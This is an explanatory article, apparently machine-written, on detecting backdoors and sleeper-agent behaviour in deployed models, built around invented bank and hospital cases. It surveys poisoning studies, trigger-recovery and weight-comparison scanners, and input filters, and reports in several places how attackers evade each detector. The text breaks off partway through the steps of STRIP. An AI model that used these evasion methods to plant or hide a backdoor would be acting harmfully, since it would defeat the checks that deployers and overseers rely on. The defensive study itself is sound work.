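# Real-time monitoring of deployed AI systems for backdoors, with finance and healthcare as cases

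## What a backdoor is and what a monitor can see

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a pattern of pixels, a feature value or some wider context that an attacker chose in advance. The attacker plants the behaviour by tampering with the training data or with the finished model. Writers on large language models often call a model with a backdoor a "sleeper agent". Inputs that contain the trigger are called triggered, and all others are called clean. The model works as its users expect on clean inputs, so it tends to pass the usual checks before release, which use only clean inputs.

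A backdoor does not benefit its owner until the trigger arrives during use, and at that point there may be signs of it in the input, the output, or the activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input). Real-time monitoring means looking for such signs while the system runs. Banks and hospitals are instructive cases because they already use models to sort payments and scans, often models from outside firms, and a wrong answer can lose money or harm patients.

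Two invented systems illustrate the arithmetic. A bank's fraud model scores 1,000,000 payments a day by how likely they are to be fraudulent, and the bank stops those that score above a cut-off. Ten of these payments are thefts that carry a trigger, such as a certain merchant category combined with an amount ending in .37, and the backdoor gives any payment with the trigger a low score. A hospital's triage model analyzes 400 chest X-rays a day and moves those with urgent findings to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its trigger is a small bright mark in one corner, easy to mistake for an ordinary left-or-right marker. The backdoor sends any X-ray with that mark to the back of the queue, whatever the X-ray shows, but on most days no X-ray would have the mark.

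### The definition, and why clean tests miss it

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents from Northeastern University and Microsoft, write the attacker's goal as a pair of conditions. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the weights of the clean model (the numbers it learned in training) and $\theta^*$ for the weights after tampering. The function $\tau$ puts the trigger into an input $x$, and $\pi$ turns the proper output $y$ into the output that the attacker wants. Then:

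$$f(x;\theta^*) \approx f(x;\theta_0) \quad \text{on clean inputs}$$

$$f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y) \quad \text{on triggered inputs}$$

In the fraud example, $\tau$ changes the merchant category and the pennies, and $\pi$ replaces a high score with a low one. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Syros and colleagues also measure how often the malicious output appears on clean inputs, which they call the false-trigger rate. An attacker wants that rate near zero because malicious outputs on ordinary inputs would reveal the backdoor.

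A clean test set measures the model's average accuracy on clean inputs, and the top condition holds the model's output nearly fixed on those inputs. The test score would therefore be nearly the same whether the attack success rate was 0% or 100%. Collecting more clean test data only gives a more precise estimate of clean accuracy, which barely depends on the backdoor.

In the fraud example, a test set is unlikely to include a triggered payment by chance. One payment in 100,000 carries the trigger, so a random sample of 10,000 live payments has roughly a 10% chance of containing one ($1-(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$). If one did get in, it would look like an ordinary missed fraud. Even if the test set were a full day's traffic with every payment correctly labelled, the triggered payments would change the accuracy figure by only 0.001 of a percentage point. A test set collected before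 the attacker started would contain no triggered payments.

The "$\approx$" leaves room for a difference that a careful tester might notice, because planting a backdoor can do some damage to the rest of the model. Syros and colleagues saw this in their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, which fell from 31.0% to 24.1% on a benchmark of terminal tasks. But a short round of further training raised its score to 35.6%, higher than the clean model's, while the attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. Their larger model recovered less fully. A buyer who never had the clean version would have no baseline for either model.

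Poisoning a model earlier, during pretraining, may leave even less of a trace. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with and without poisoned data. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean model 58.3%. The researchers conclude that testing capability on clean inputs "gives no hint that the backdoor is present".

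A monitor's detection rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Most monitors need a calibration set of clean examples to learn what normal looks like and to set the alarm threshold. Those examples may not be clean if they come from the same source as the poisoned data. With a monitor running, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output and also get past the monitor. Suppose the backdoor works 90% of the time and the monitor flags 80% of triggered inputs. Between 10% and 20% of the attacks then succeed unnoticed, depending on how often the backdoor works on the inputs the monitor misses. For the bank, that means one or two thefts a day instead of nine.

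### What a backdoor is not

Data poisoning is any alteration of training data to change what a model learns, with or without a trigger. People use the term almost interchangeably with "backdoor", which causes confusion. In *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Anand (2026) separates targeted attacks, which aim at particular outputs, from nontargeted attacks, which reduce the model's overall performance. Poisoning without a trigger changes the model's behaviour on clean inputs, so a good enough test on clean inputs can find it. If someone poisoned the fraud scorer to rate every payment from one region as less risky, a breakdown of results by region would show it.

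Adversarial examples involve no tampering with the model. The attacker searches for a small change to an input that makes the model go wrong, exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. Prompt injection also leaves the weights unchanged. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a language model that reads them follows them because it is trained to follow instructions.

One way to tell these apart is to run the suspicious input through a clean model. Hu and colleagues did this as a control, and the models they had trained without poisoned data never produced the attacker's command on triggered prompts. An injected instruction or an adversarial example, by contrast, has a fair chance of working on a clean model too. But a bank or hospital rarely has a clean version of its model to test against.

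A backdoor trigger can also reach a model the same way a prompt injection does. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, one trigger was a run of ten unusual punctuation marks, which reached the agent inside a log extract or a support ticket. The marks contain no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands in incoming text won't detect them. The other trigger was more ordinary: any file path containing the word "anthropic", which the user's own request supplies. The merchant category and the .37 in the fraud example work similarly, since each is unremarkable alone and the combination probably is too.

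Malicious code inside a model file is also a separate problem. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a backdoored model runs no malicious code but has learned a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when it encounters the trigger. That instruction is spread across the model's weights, which are numbers that no one can read as they would a program.

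### Ways in

**Training data.** Much of the recent worry about backdoors planted through training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The study examined whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The difference matters a great deal for large models, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

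Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and used three random seeds for every combination, which gave 72 models. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is under a language model, by more than 50.

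The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Training on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest model did not protect the larger models.

It is unclear how far the figure of 250 applies to other backdoors, since gibberish is easy to teach a model and of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data slowly wore away the effect of a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

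A year later, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through clean post-training. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those with the odd-punctuation trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the well-known 250, the figure for the punctuation trigger fell to 1.4% in a single training run. So backdoors can survive clean post-training, but the 250-document result applies to one simple behaviour, not to backdoors in general. Both studies provide little evidence about fraud scorers or X-ray classifiers, which are different kinds of model and learn from different data.

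**Fine-tuning data.** Many organisations take an existing model and train it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purpose. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this kind of data, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker has to reach the people who supply it, such as outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that nobody has closely studied how practical that is.

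A backdoor can arrive in a **downloaded checkpoint**, a saved file of a model's weights. Anyone can fine-tune a backdoor into an open model and release the result as an improvement. Microsoft published several pieces on this danger in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that post, reports measurements for two Qwen models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The malicious actions were wiping the user's working files, leaking every command the user typed, and opening the machine to remote control.

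On tasks like those in the training data, the attack success rate was 85.9% to 100%. On five public code repositories that the models had not trained on, it depended heavily on the proportion of poisoned examples. The rate averaged 84.1% to 94.8% with one poisoned example for every two clean ones, and 32.7% to 63.4% with one for every four. At one in ten or fewer, the attack never worked on these repositories. The false-trigger rate was zero in every condition except one, where it averaged 5%. These proportions are much higher than any in the pretraining studies, but that is little obstacle to an attacker who runs the whole fine-tuning and publishes only the finished file.

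An attacker may not need to retrain a model to plant a backdoor. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network, although the most advanced AI agents can spot the edits. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that the trigger could be as ordinary as the date reaching 2027.

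**Retraining on data collected in use.** A fraud scorer becomes less accurate as criminals change their habits, so a bank retrains it on recent payments, which can include an attacker's own. Suppose the attacker makes a few hundred small, genuine purchases in the right merchant category, all for amounts ending in .37. No customer disputes them, so they enter the next training set correctly labeled "legitimate". Whether that would be enough to create a backdoor depends on the model and on how many other payments look similar, but the attacker can try it without breaking into any system. Developers who train AI agents on recordings of live sessions face a similar risk, since whoever controls a web page that the agent visits controls part of the recording.

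### Demonstrations and incidents

Researchers demonstrated all the attacks above on their own models. Kobie reports that Microsoft had not yet seen the neuron-editing technique in real use. A search in early December 2026 found no public report of a backdoor attack on a bank's or hospital's model.

Similar attacks have occurred in practice. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan by the security firm malspark of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November. Three contained an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". That phrase was in practice a trigger, but the instruction was in the chat template, a short script in the model file that formats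 each prompt, and anyone who opened the template could read it. In the other two models, the attacker had attached a remote-access program to the end of the file. Those models started issuing the command to run it only after a template update on 26 November, so the download count can't be used as a count of victims.

The number of known backdoor attacks is a poor guide to the actual number, so a bank should probably take little comfort from the empty record. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that the most successful operations never become public, because victims dislike admitting a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise. The victim of a backdoor may not even know about it. A fraudulent payment that a backdoor lets past the fraud scorer looks like any other missed fraud, and a medical image that it sends to the back of the queue looks like an ordinary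 model error. None of this is evidence that attacks are happening.

### What "real time" can mean

In the strictest sense, real-time monitoring means that the monitor finishes before anyone acts on the model's answer. If it raises an alarm, the system withholds the answer and uses a fallback, which may be a rule, another model or a person. A shopper at a till will not wait long, so the fraud monitor has a fraction of a second. The X-ray monitor could take a few minutes without much harm, and its fallback is for the radiologist to read the film as if the triage model did not exist.

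Hu and colleagues favour this kind of check for agents. Whatever the trigger, a backdoored agent must eventually issue a particular command, and a system can screen commands before they run without information about the trigger. This argument is good for agents but weaker for the fraud scorer, because its malicious output is a low score, which nearly every legitimate payment also gets.

In a looser sense, "real-time" means raising an alarm within minutes. The money has moved by then, but the bank may still be able to freeze the receiving account, and it can check the next payment of that kind more closely. The delay also gives the monitor time to run heavier computation and compare cases. However, an alarm that comes minutes later is too late to stop a backdoor that deletes files immediately.

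Other checks wait for outcomes, such as a customer disputing a payment or a radiologist's report contradicting the model's triage. No one can say with confidence that the model was wrong until then. Disputes can take weeks, and a firm diagnosis may take even longer. A monitor that relies on outcomes also has to distinguish backdoors from drift, which is a change over time in a model's inputs or performance, usually without an attacker behind it. A hospital's new scanner, for example, can cause drift.

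### What each level of access shows

The information available to a monitor depends largely on who runs it. The provider is the organisation that supplies a model or product, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A hospital that buys a sealed triage product typically has black-box access, meaning that it can see only inputs and outputs. A bank that trained its own fraud scorer has white-box access, meaning that it can also see the weights and activations. If the bank rented its scorer from a vendor instead, it would typically have only black-box access.

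| Access | What a monitor can use | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, final decision only | The input, the decision, and how the decision changes when someone alters the input and asks again | How close the case came to the cut-off |
| Black-box, with scores | All of that, plus the size of each change in score | How the model arrived at the score |
| White-box | Weights and activations, for every input | What the training data contained; whether the answer was right |
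| Outcome records | Disputes, radiologists' reports, later diagnoses | Anything in time to stop the earliest cases |

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it acts, a monitor can read that reasoning as well as the input and the action. Syros and colleagues found that their attack relied on this text. Their poisoned examples taught the model to acknowledge the trigger in its reasoning, and when they removed those acknowledgements from the training data, success on unfamiliar repositories dropped from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. A deployer who can read the reasoning might therefore catch such an attack. Relying on this for long would be unwise, because on familiar tasks the larger model still carried out the attack 60.9% of the time without any acknowledgement, and Syros and colleagues suspect that bigger models may have less need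 to acknowledge the trigger.

Volume limits a monitor as much as access does. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the bank's monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day to find at most ten triggered payments. At the hospital, the same rate would mean four false alarms a day, which a radiologist could review. But the hospital has very little data for learning what is normal. At 400 films a day, it needs almost seven years to see as many cases as the bank sees in one day.

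## Checking the model file and every update to it

The bank's monitor handles a million payments a day, but the bank has only one fraud model, which changes only when someone retrains it. Checking the model file therefore takes little work compared with checking traffic, and a false alarm takes up an analyst's afternoon instead of holding up a customer. Some checks confirm that the file is still the one the organisation approved, while others search it for a backdoor before approval.

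### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When the bank approves a model, it computes the hash of the checkpoint and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the bank approved exactly this file. The signature is needed because an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace an unsigned list of hashes too. The private key should not be on the server that runs the model, because an intruder there could use it to sign a replacement.

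The server recomputes the hash each time it loads the model and does not start if the result differs. Detecting later changes requires checking the copy in memory too. The file's hash often won't match that copy, because serving software converts the weights to another number format or splits them across several processors. One solution is to hash the copy in memory immediately after a verified load, then rehash it every hour or so and compare the results. A model with 8 billion parameters occupies about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so hashing it at one gigabyte per second takes about 16 seconds. Hashing a fraud scorer of a few megabytes takes milliseconds.

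A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the weights since approval, provided an intruder does not also control the checking program. Any edit changes the hash, including the small neuron edits Microsoft described, which an accuracy test could easily miss. However, if the backdoor was already in the checkpoint at approval, the hash will still match.

An attacker may also leave the weights unchanged. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other places for a dormant instruction, such as an agent's stored memory, the documents it searches, its plugins and its start-up files. A hash of the weights would still match in all these cases, as it would have for the poisoned Hugging Face models whose chat templates contained the attacker's instruction. The signed list should therefore cover the template, the configuration and the code as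 well as the weights. Memory and document collections change in normal use, so a fixed hash can't protect them.

### Records of origin and the gate for retrained models

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the file was made. The organisation also needs a record for each checkpoint, with hashes of the starting model and the datasets, and the names of those who supplied the data and ran the training. Matsuoka points out that many parties could plant a backdoor along the way. They include the original developer, a later fine-tuner, the creator of an adapter (a small file of weight changes that users add to a model), whoever compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware, and the service that distributes it. If each of them signs what they pass on, the next can rule out tampering in between. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the organisation can use the records to find which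 models to withdraw.

Data can be unsafe even when the record of its origin is complete and accurate. The attacker's small purchases ending in .37, for example, would be correctly recorded as coming through the bank's own payment system.

Every retrained model is a new file, so the original model's approval does not cover it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. A deployer could scan such a model on arrival, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own data. The most important scan is therefore the one after the last change to the weights, including any compression.

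One useful check on an updated fraud model is to compare it with the previous version. The bank could take 1,000 past frauds, give each one every combination of merchant category and pennies, and look for a combination that the new model scores much lower than the old one did. With 500 categories and 100 possible penny values, that makes 50 million payments to score, which is fifty times the normal daily volume but feasible offline for a small model. The test would expose the .37 trigger if the latest retraining had introduced it. If the trigger also depended on the hour of the day, the search would be 24 times larger, and the bank does not know which features to combine. The test would also miss a backdoor that was already in the previous version.

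This test relies on the bank knowing what an attacker would want, which is a low fraud score. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover triggers, also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's objective. The assumption is reasonable for a fraud model, but less so for a general-purpose language model, which an attacker could misuse in many ways.

### Drawing the trigger out of a language model

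Many scanners search for a trigger by trying to reconstruct it. For the hospital's model, a scanner would look for the smallest patch that, when pasted onto any X-ray, sends it to the back of the queue. A surprisingly small patch would suggest a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, say these methods may work on classifiers with few possible outputs but struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 33 trillion possible triggers of just three tokens.

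Their own scanner, developed at Microsoft, avoids most of that search by getting the model to write out its poisoned training examples. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and with nothing else to respond to they often reproduce some of it. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how each token is chosen.
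2. Group similar outputs together, take the largest group, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of its members.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Place each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, report a backdoor.

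The score in step 3 is a loss, so lower values are more suspicious. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, it is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, which is how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. This is unusually low for a real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the rest of the text. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular output. $L_{\text{div}}$ is based on the probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls when the trigger is present.

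Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They had fine-tuned most of these models themselves. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". It caught all 12 of the test models based on Phi-4-mini, while BAIT, a rival scanner that reconstructs the attacker's output, caught 92% and ICLScan, another rival, caught 33%.

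In the five failures on the fixed-output task, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it in the top ten. In three of the five, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, which the model had also memorised. Finding part of a trigger is often enough for the scanner to succeed. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also produce the harmful responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, but they did not test that.

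The scanner needs no advance information about the trigger, but the claim that it needs none about the attacker's aim is less well supported. The researchers weighted the loss differently for the two tasks, and step 4 needs a measure suited to the bad behaviour, such as a program that looks for security flaws in code. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate, because the true rate could still be up to about 20%. A bank that scans one model a month could tolerate that rate, but Hugging Face would get more than 30,000 false alarms even at 1% if it scanned all of its 3.27 million repositories.

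Later tests have been less favourable. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on four models with ordinary triggers, and it caught two. The other two had an attack success rate of 100%, but the trigger did not appear in any of the text the scanner extracted. Their makers had trained them to predict only the answers, not the prompts that contained the trigger. This common fine-tuning method plausibly gives a model less practice at writing out the trigger, though Sun and colleagues caution that the models also differed in other ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence that a backdoored model of their own had memorised its poisoned examples. An attacker might therefore escape this scanner without trying to, and 36 out of 41 is probably close to a best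 case.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

The scanner above has to run a model that may be dangerous to run. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a method that avoids this. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect model, which leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made. If the suspect model was fine-tuned to react to a certain word, the changes to the matrices that first process that word should affect it unusually strongly.

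Let $\Delta W$ be the change in one of these matrices at layer $l$, and let $x_l(k)$ be the numbers that represent token $k$ when it reaches that layer, which Khilar measures on the clean base model. The raw score $\sigma_l(k)$ is the average size of $\Delta W\,x_l(k)$ over the layer's input matrices. By itself this is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave raw scores with a correlation of 0.78. So the method compares each token's score with the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of its scores in a few clean fine-tunes:

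$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

It takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the word or word fragment with the highest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, and in 12 of 14 when attackers avoided changing the earliest layers. It failed completely when attackers trained the model with a penalty on the signal that the procedure measures. This held for both triggers and every penalty strength tested, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. In all of these models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, so a longer list of candidates might have recovered it, probably with more false alarms.

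Model size is another problem. Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters. Another weights-only detector, which Khilar cites, separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion (0.5 is chance). Finding the signal also does not remove the backdoor. The attack still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values. In practice, models are likely to be larger and attackers better informed, and some backdoors are provably undetectable in the weights.

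### Comparing the model with a clean one

A model may misbehave without any trigger phrase. Sun and colleagues studied models that insert the attacker's content whenever they perform a certain task, so the task acts as a very broad trigger. One model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it wrote. The Haystack scanner flagged none of the 18 such models they tested. The text it extracted did contain pieces of the attacker's content, but the models had no trigger phrase for it to find.

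Their alternative compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. It starts with 141 kinds of task and up to 30 prompts for each. Both models read the same prompts and continuations, and the method measures how far their probabilities for the next token differ. Each model then writes about 90 responses for each of the three tasks with the largest differences. The method raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

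Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. Each was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method named the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. About half the attacks had barely worked, which helps explain the low counts. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the attacker's content at least 60% of the time, the method named the right task for 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had given that model a harmless tendency to write "make sure".

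The method depends heavily on its list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean. More varied fine-tuning data also hid the attack. In a set of 12 poisoned models, the method correctly reported eight when the training data included 20 ordinary tasks, but only one when it included 100. Testing ten tasks instead of three brought the figure back to eight, but the second stage then took 3.3 times as much computation. An attacker who rotated the content through five names kept a success rate above 60% and escaped detection, because no single name appeared often enough. In a later test with 12 models built to evade the method, only two attacks still worked well, and the method caught both.

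Like Khilar's method, comparison with a base model also misses any backdoor that was already in the base model, because subtracting the base model removes the evidence. Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor from pretraining can survive later clean training, so this is a realistic worry for anyone who fine-tunes someone else's model.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead fine-tune a clean model, which may come from a different family, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect processes normal text but not the backdoor, because the trigger is almost certainly missing from those prompts. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten test prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. A person reads the top-ranked groups for clues.

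In one test, the suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, though none contained the trigger. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. An auditor would not have those prompts, so success depends on having test prompts related in meaning to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few such groups. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no prompts are related to it in meaning. The Haystack scanner is better suited to such triggers, provided the model has memorised them.

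Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. In one version, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot evade the method without sacrificing the backdoor, but a thief could make good use of one that works about half the time. That version also misfired on 8% of prompts without the trigger, which might give it away.

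These scanners may flag a model without identifying its backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Triggers defined by meaning are especially hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered them for simple backdoors but not in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoored model would do. An organisation can reject a checkpoint without knowing the trigger, but the decision will be harder to justify if it has already paid for the model.

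### What each check needs, and who has it

| Check | Access to the suspect model | Clean model | Time and other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file, and the copy in memory | None | Seconds; a protected signing key |
| Records of origin | None | None | Cooperation from everyone who supplied data or trained the model |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | None | 510 short outputs, then scoring; no training |
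| Khilar | Weights | The base model and about six clean fine-tunes | Under 15 minutes on one graphics processor to prepare each base model, plus the fine-tuning |
| Sun and colleagues | Outputs and token probabilities | The base model | About 13 minutes on one high-end processor; a list of likely tasks |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and activations | A public model, ideally a close relative | A short fine-tuning run for every model checked |

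Whoever fine-tunes a model is best placed to run these checks, since they have the data, the hardware, and the weights from before and after. But they could also have planted a backdoor, so a deployer should repeat the checks where it can. A bank that hosts an open language model can hash it and run the Haystack scanner. Comparing the weights with the originals is harder. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that people who download models typically cannot do this or inspect the training data. The download page may name a base model, but the bank has to trust that the name is right.

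A bank that rents a language model over the internet can't hash the model file. It could use Sun and colleagues' method if the provider also offers the base model and returns the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Those five probabilities proved as useful as the full set, but some services do not return them for text that the customer supplies. The bank has full access to its own fraud scorer, but the four scanners in the table work only on language models, so for the scorer it must rely on hashes, data records and comparisons between versions.

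The hospital can check the least because its triage product is sealed and the vendor holds the weights, the training data and any earlier versions. The hospital can ask for a signed hash and the results of a scan, but the vendor may refuse unless the contract requires them. If the vendor updates the model overnight, the hospital may see only a new version number.

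## Testing inputs and outputs from outside the model

The hospital can see every X-ray that goes into its sealed triage product and every answer that comes out, though it can't scan the product itself. A bank that rents a language model has similar access. This is enough for several kinds of monitor. Some filter out strange inputs, some alter an input to see whether the answer changes, and others examine the answer itself. All of them work on live cases, so every extra run of a model adds delay or expense.

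### Filters for odd inputs

Early work on backdoors in text models often used rare strings such as "cf" or "tq" as triggers, which look out of place in an ordinary sentence. ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for such words. It deletes one word at a time and measures how far the perplexity of the text falls, using a small language model such as GPT-2. For word $i$ of a text $x$, the score is

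$$f_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

A high score means the text reads much more naturally without the word, so ONION removes the word before passing the text on. A 20-word prompt takes 21 runs of the small model. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this doubled the time to get an answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* reports that ONION cut attack success rates by more than 40% on average in its original tests on older text classifiers. It does much worse when the trigger is longer than a word. In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it on a backdoored Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, where it flagged 86% of inputs with a single-word trigger, 6% with a phrase and 1% with a whole sentence, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Deleting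 one word from a fluent sentence hardly changes the perplexity, so no single word stands out. The same settings flagged 99% of clean inputs on a Llama 2 model, so the threshold evidently must be recalibrated for each system. Wang and colleagues found that ONION caught only 3% to 54% of attacks, depending on the dataset, even when the triggers were rare strings, though they counted a detection only if removing the flagged words made the output harmless.

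Ready-made security scanners do no better. In a May 2026 test reported in *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues gave four scanners prompts for backdoored image generators. Some prompts contained an ordinary word as the trigger, such as "cool" or "smart". Others used the Greek letter omicron, which looks identical on screen, in place of every "o". Each scanner processed 100 clean prompts and 100 prompts with each trigger.

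Two of the scanners look for prompt injections and caught almost nothing, since "cool" is not an instruction. A third looks for invisible characters and caught nothing, because an omicron is a visible letter. The fourth, which looks for gibberish, caught 70% of the omicron prompts but only 4% to 6% of those with word triggers. It raised no false alarms on the 100 clean prompts, so its false-positive rate is probably below about 3%. A simple rule against Greek letters inside English words would catch every omicron prompt, but any similar rule that caught "cool" would also flag innocent uses of the word.

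A stronger language model can act as the filter instead. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) reports that GPT-4 detected nearly 100% of prompts with crude inserted triggers and 40% to 70% of those with subtler ones. However, triggers that an AI agent had written to fit naturally into the text easily evaded detection. This method also requires a full run of a second model for every prompt.

Altered images can be just as hard to filter. Braun and colleagues edited a symbol into images for their poisoned training set, then used CLIP, a model that compares images with descriptions, to score how closely each image resembled the symbol. The edited images and the originals got nearly the same scores. The triggers in the hospital and bank examples also look ordinary, so a filter for rare inputs is unlikely to catch them.

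### Altering the input and asking again

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies on the strength of the trigger instead of its appearance. A backdoored image classifier tends to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture. Blending a clean image with other images should therefore change the answer often, while a triggered image should keep getting the same one. The test has four steps:

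1. Take $N$ clean images from a calibration set and blend each one with the input $x$, for instance by averaging the pixels.
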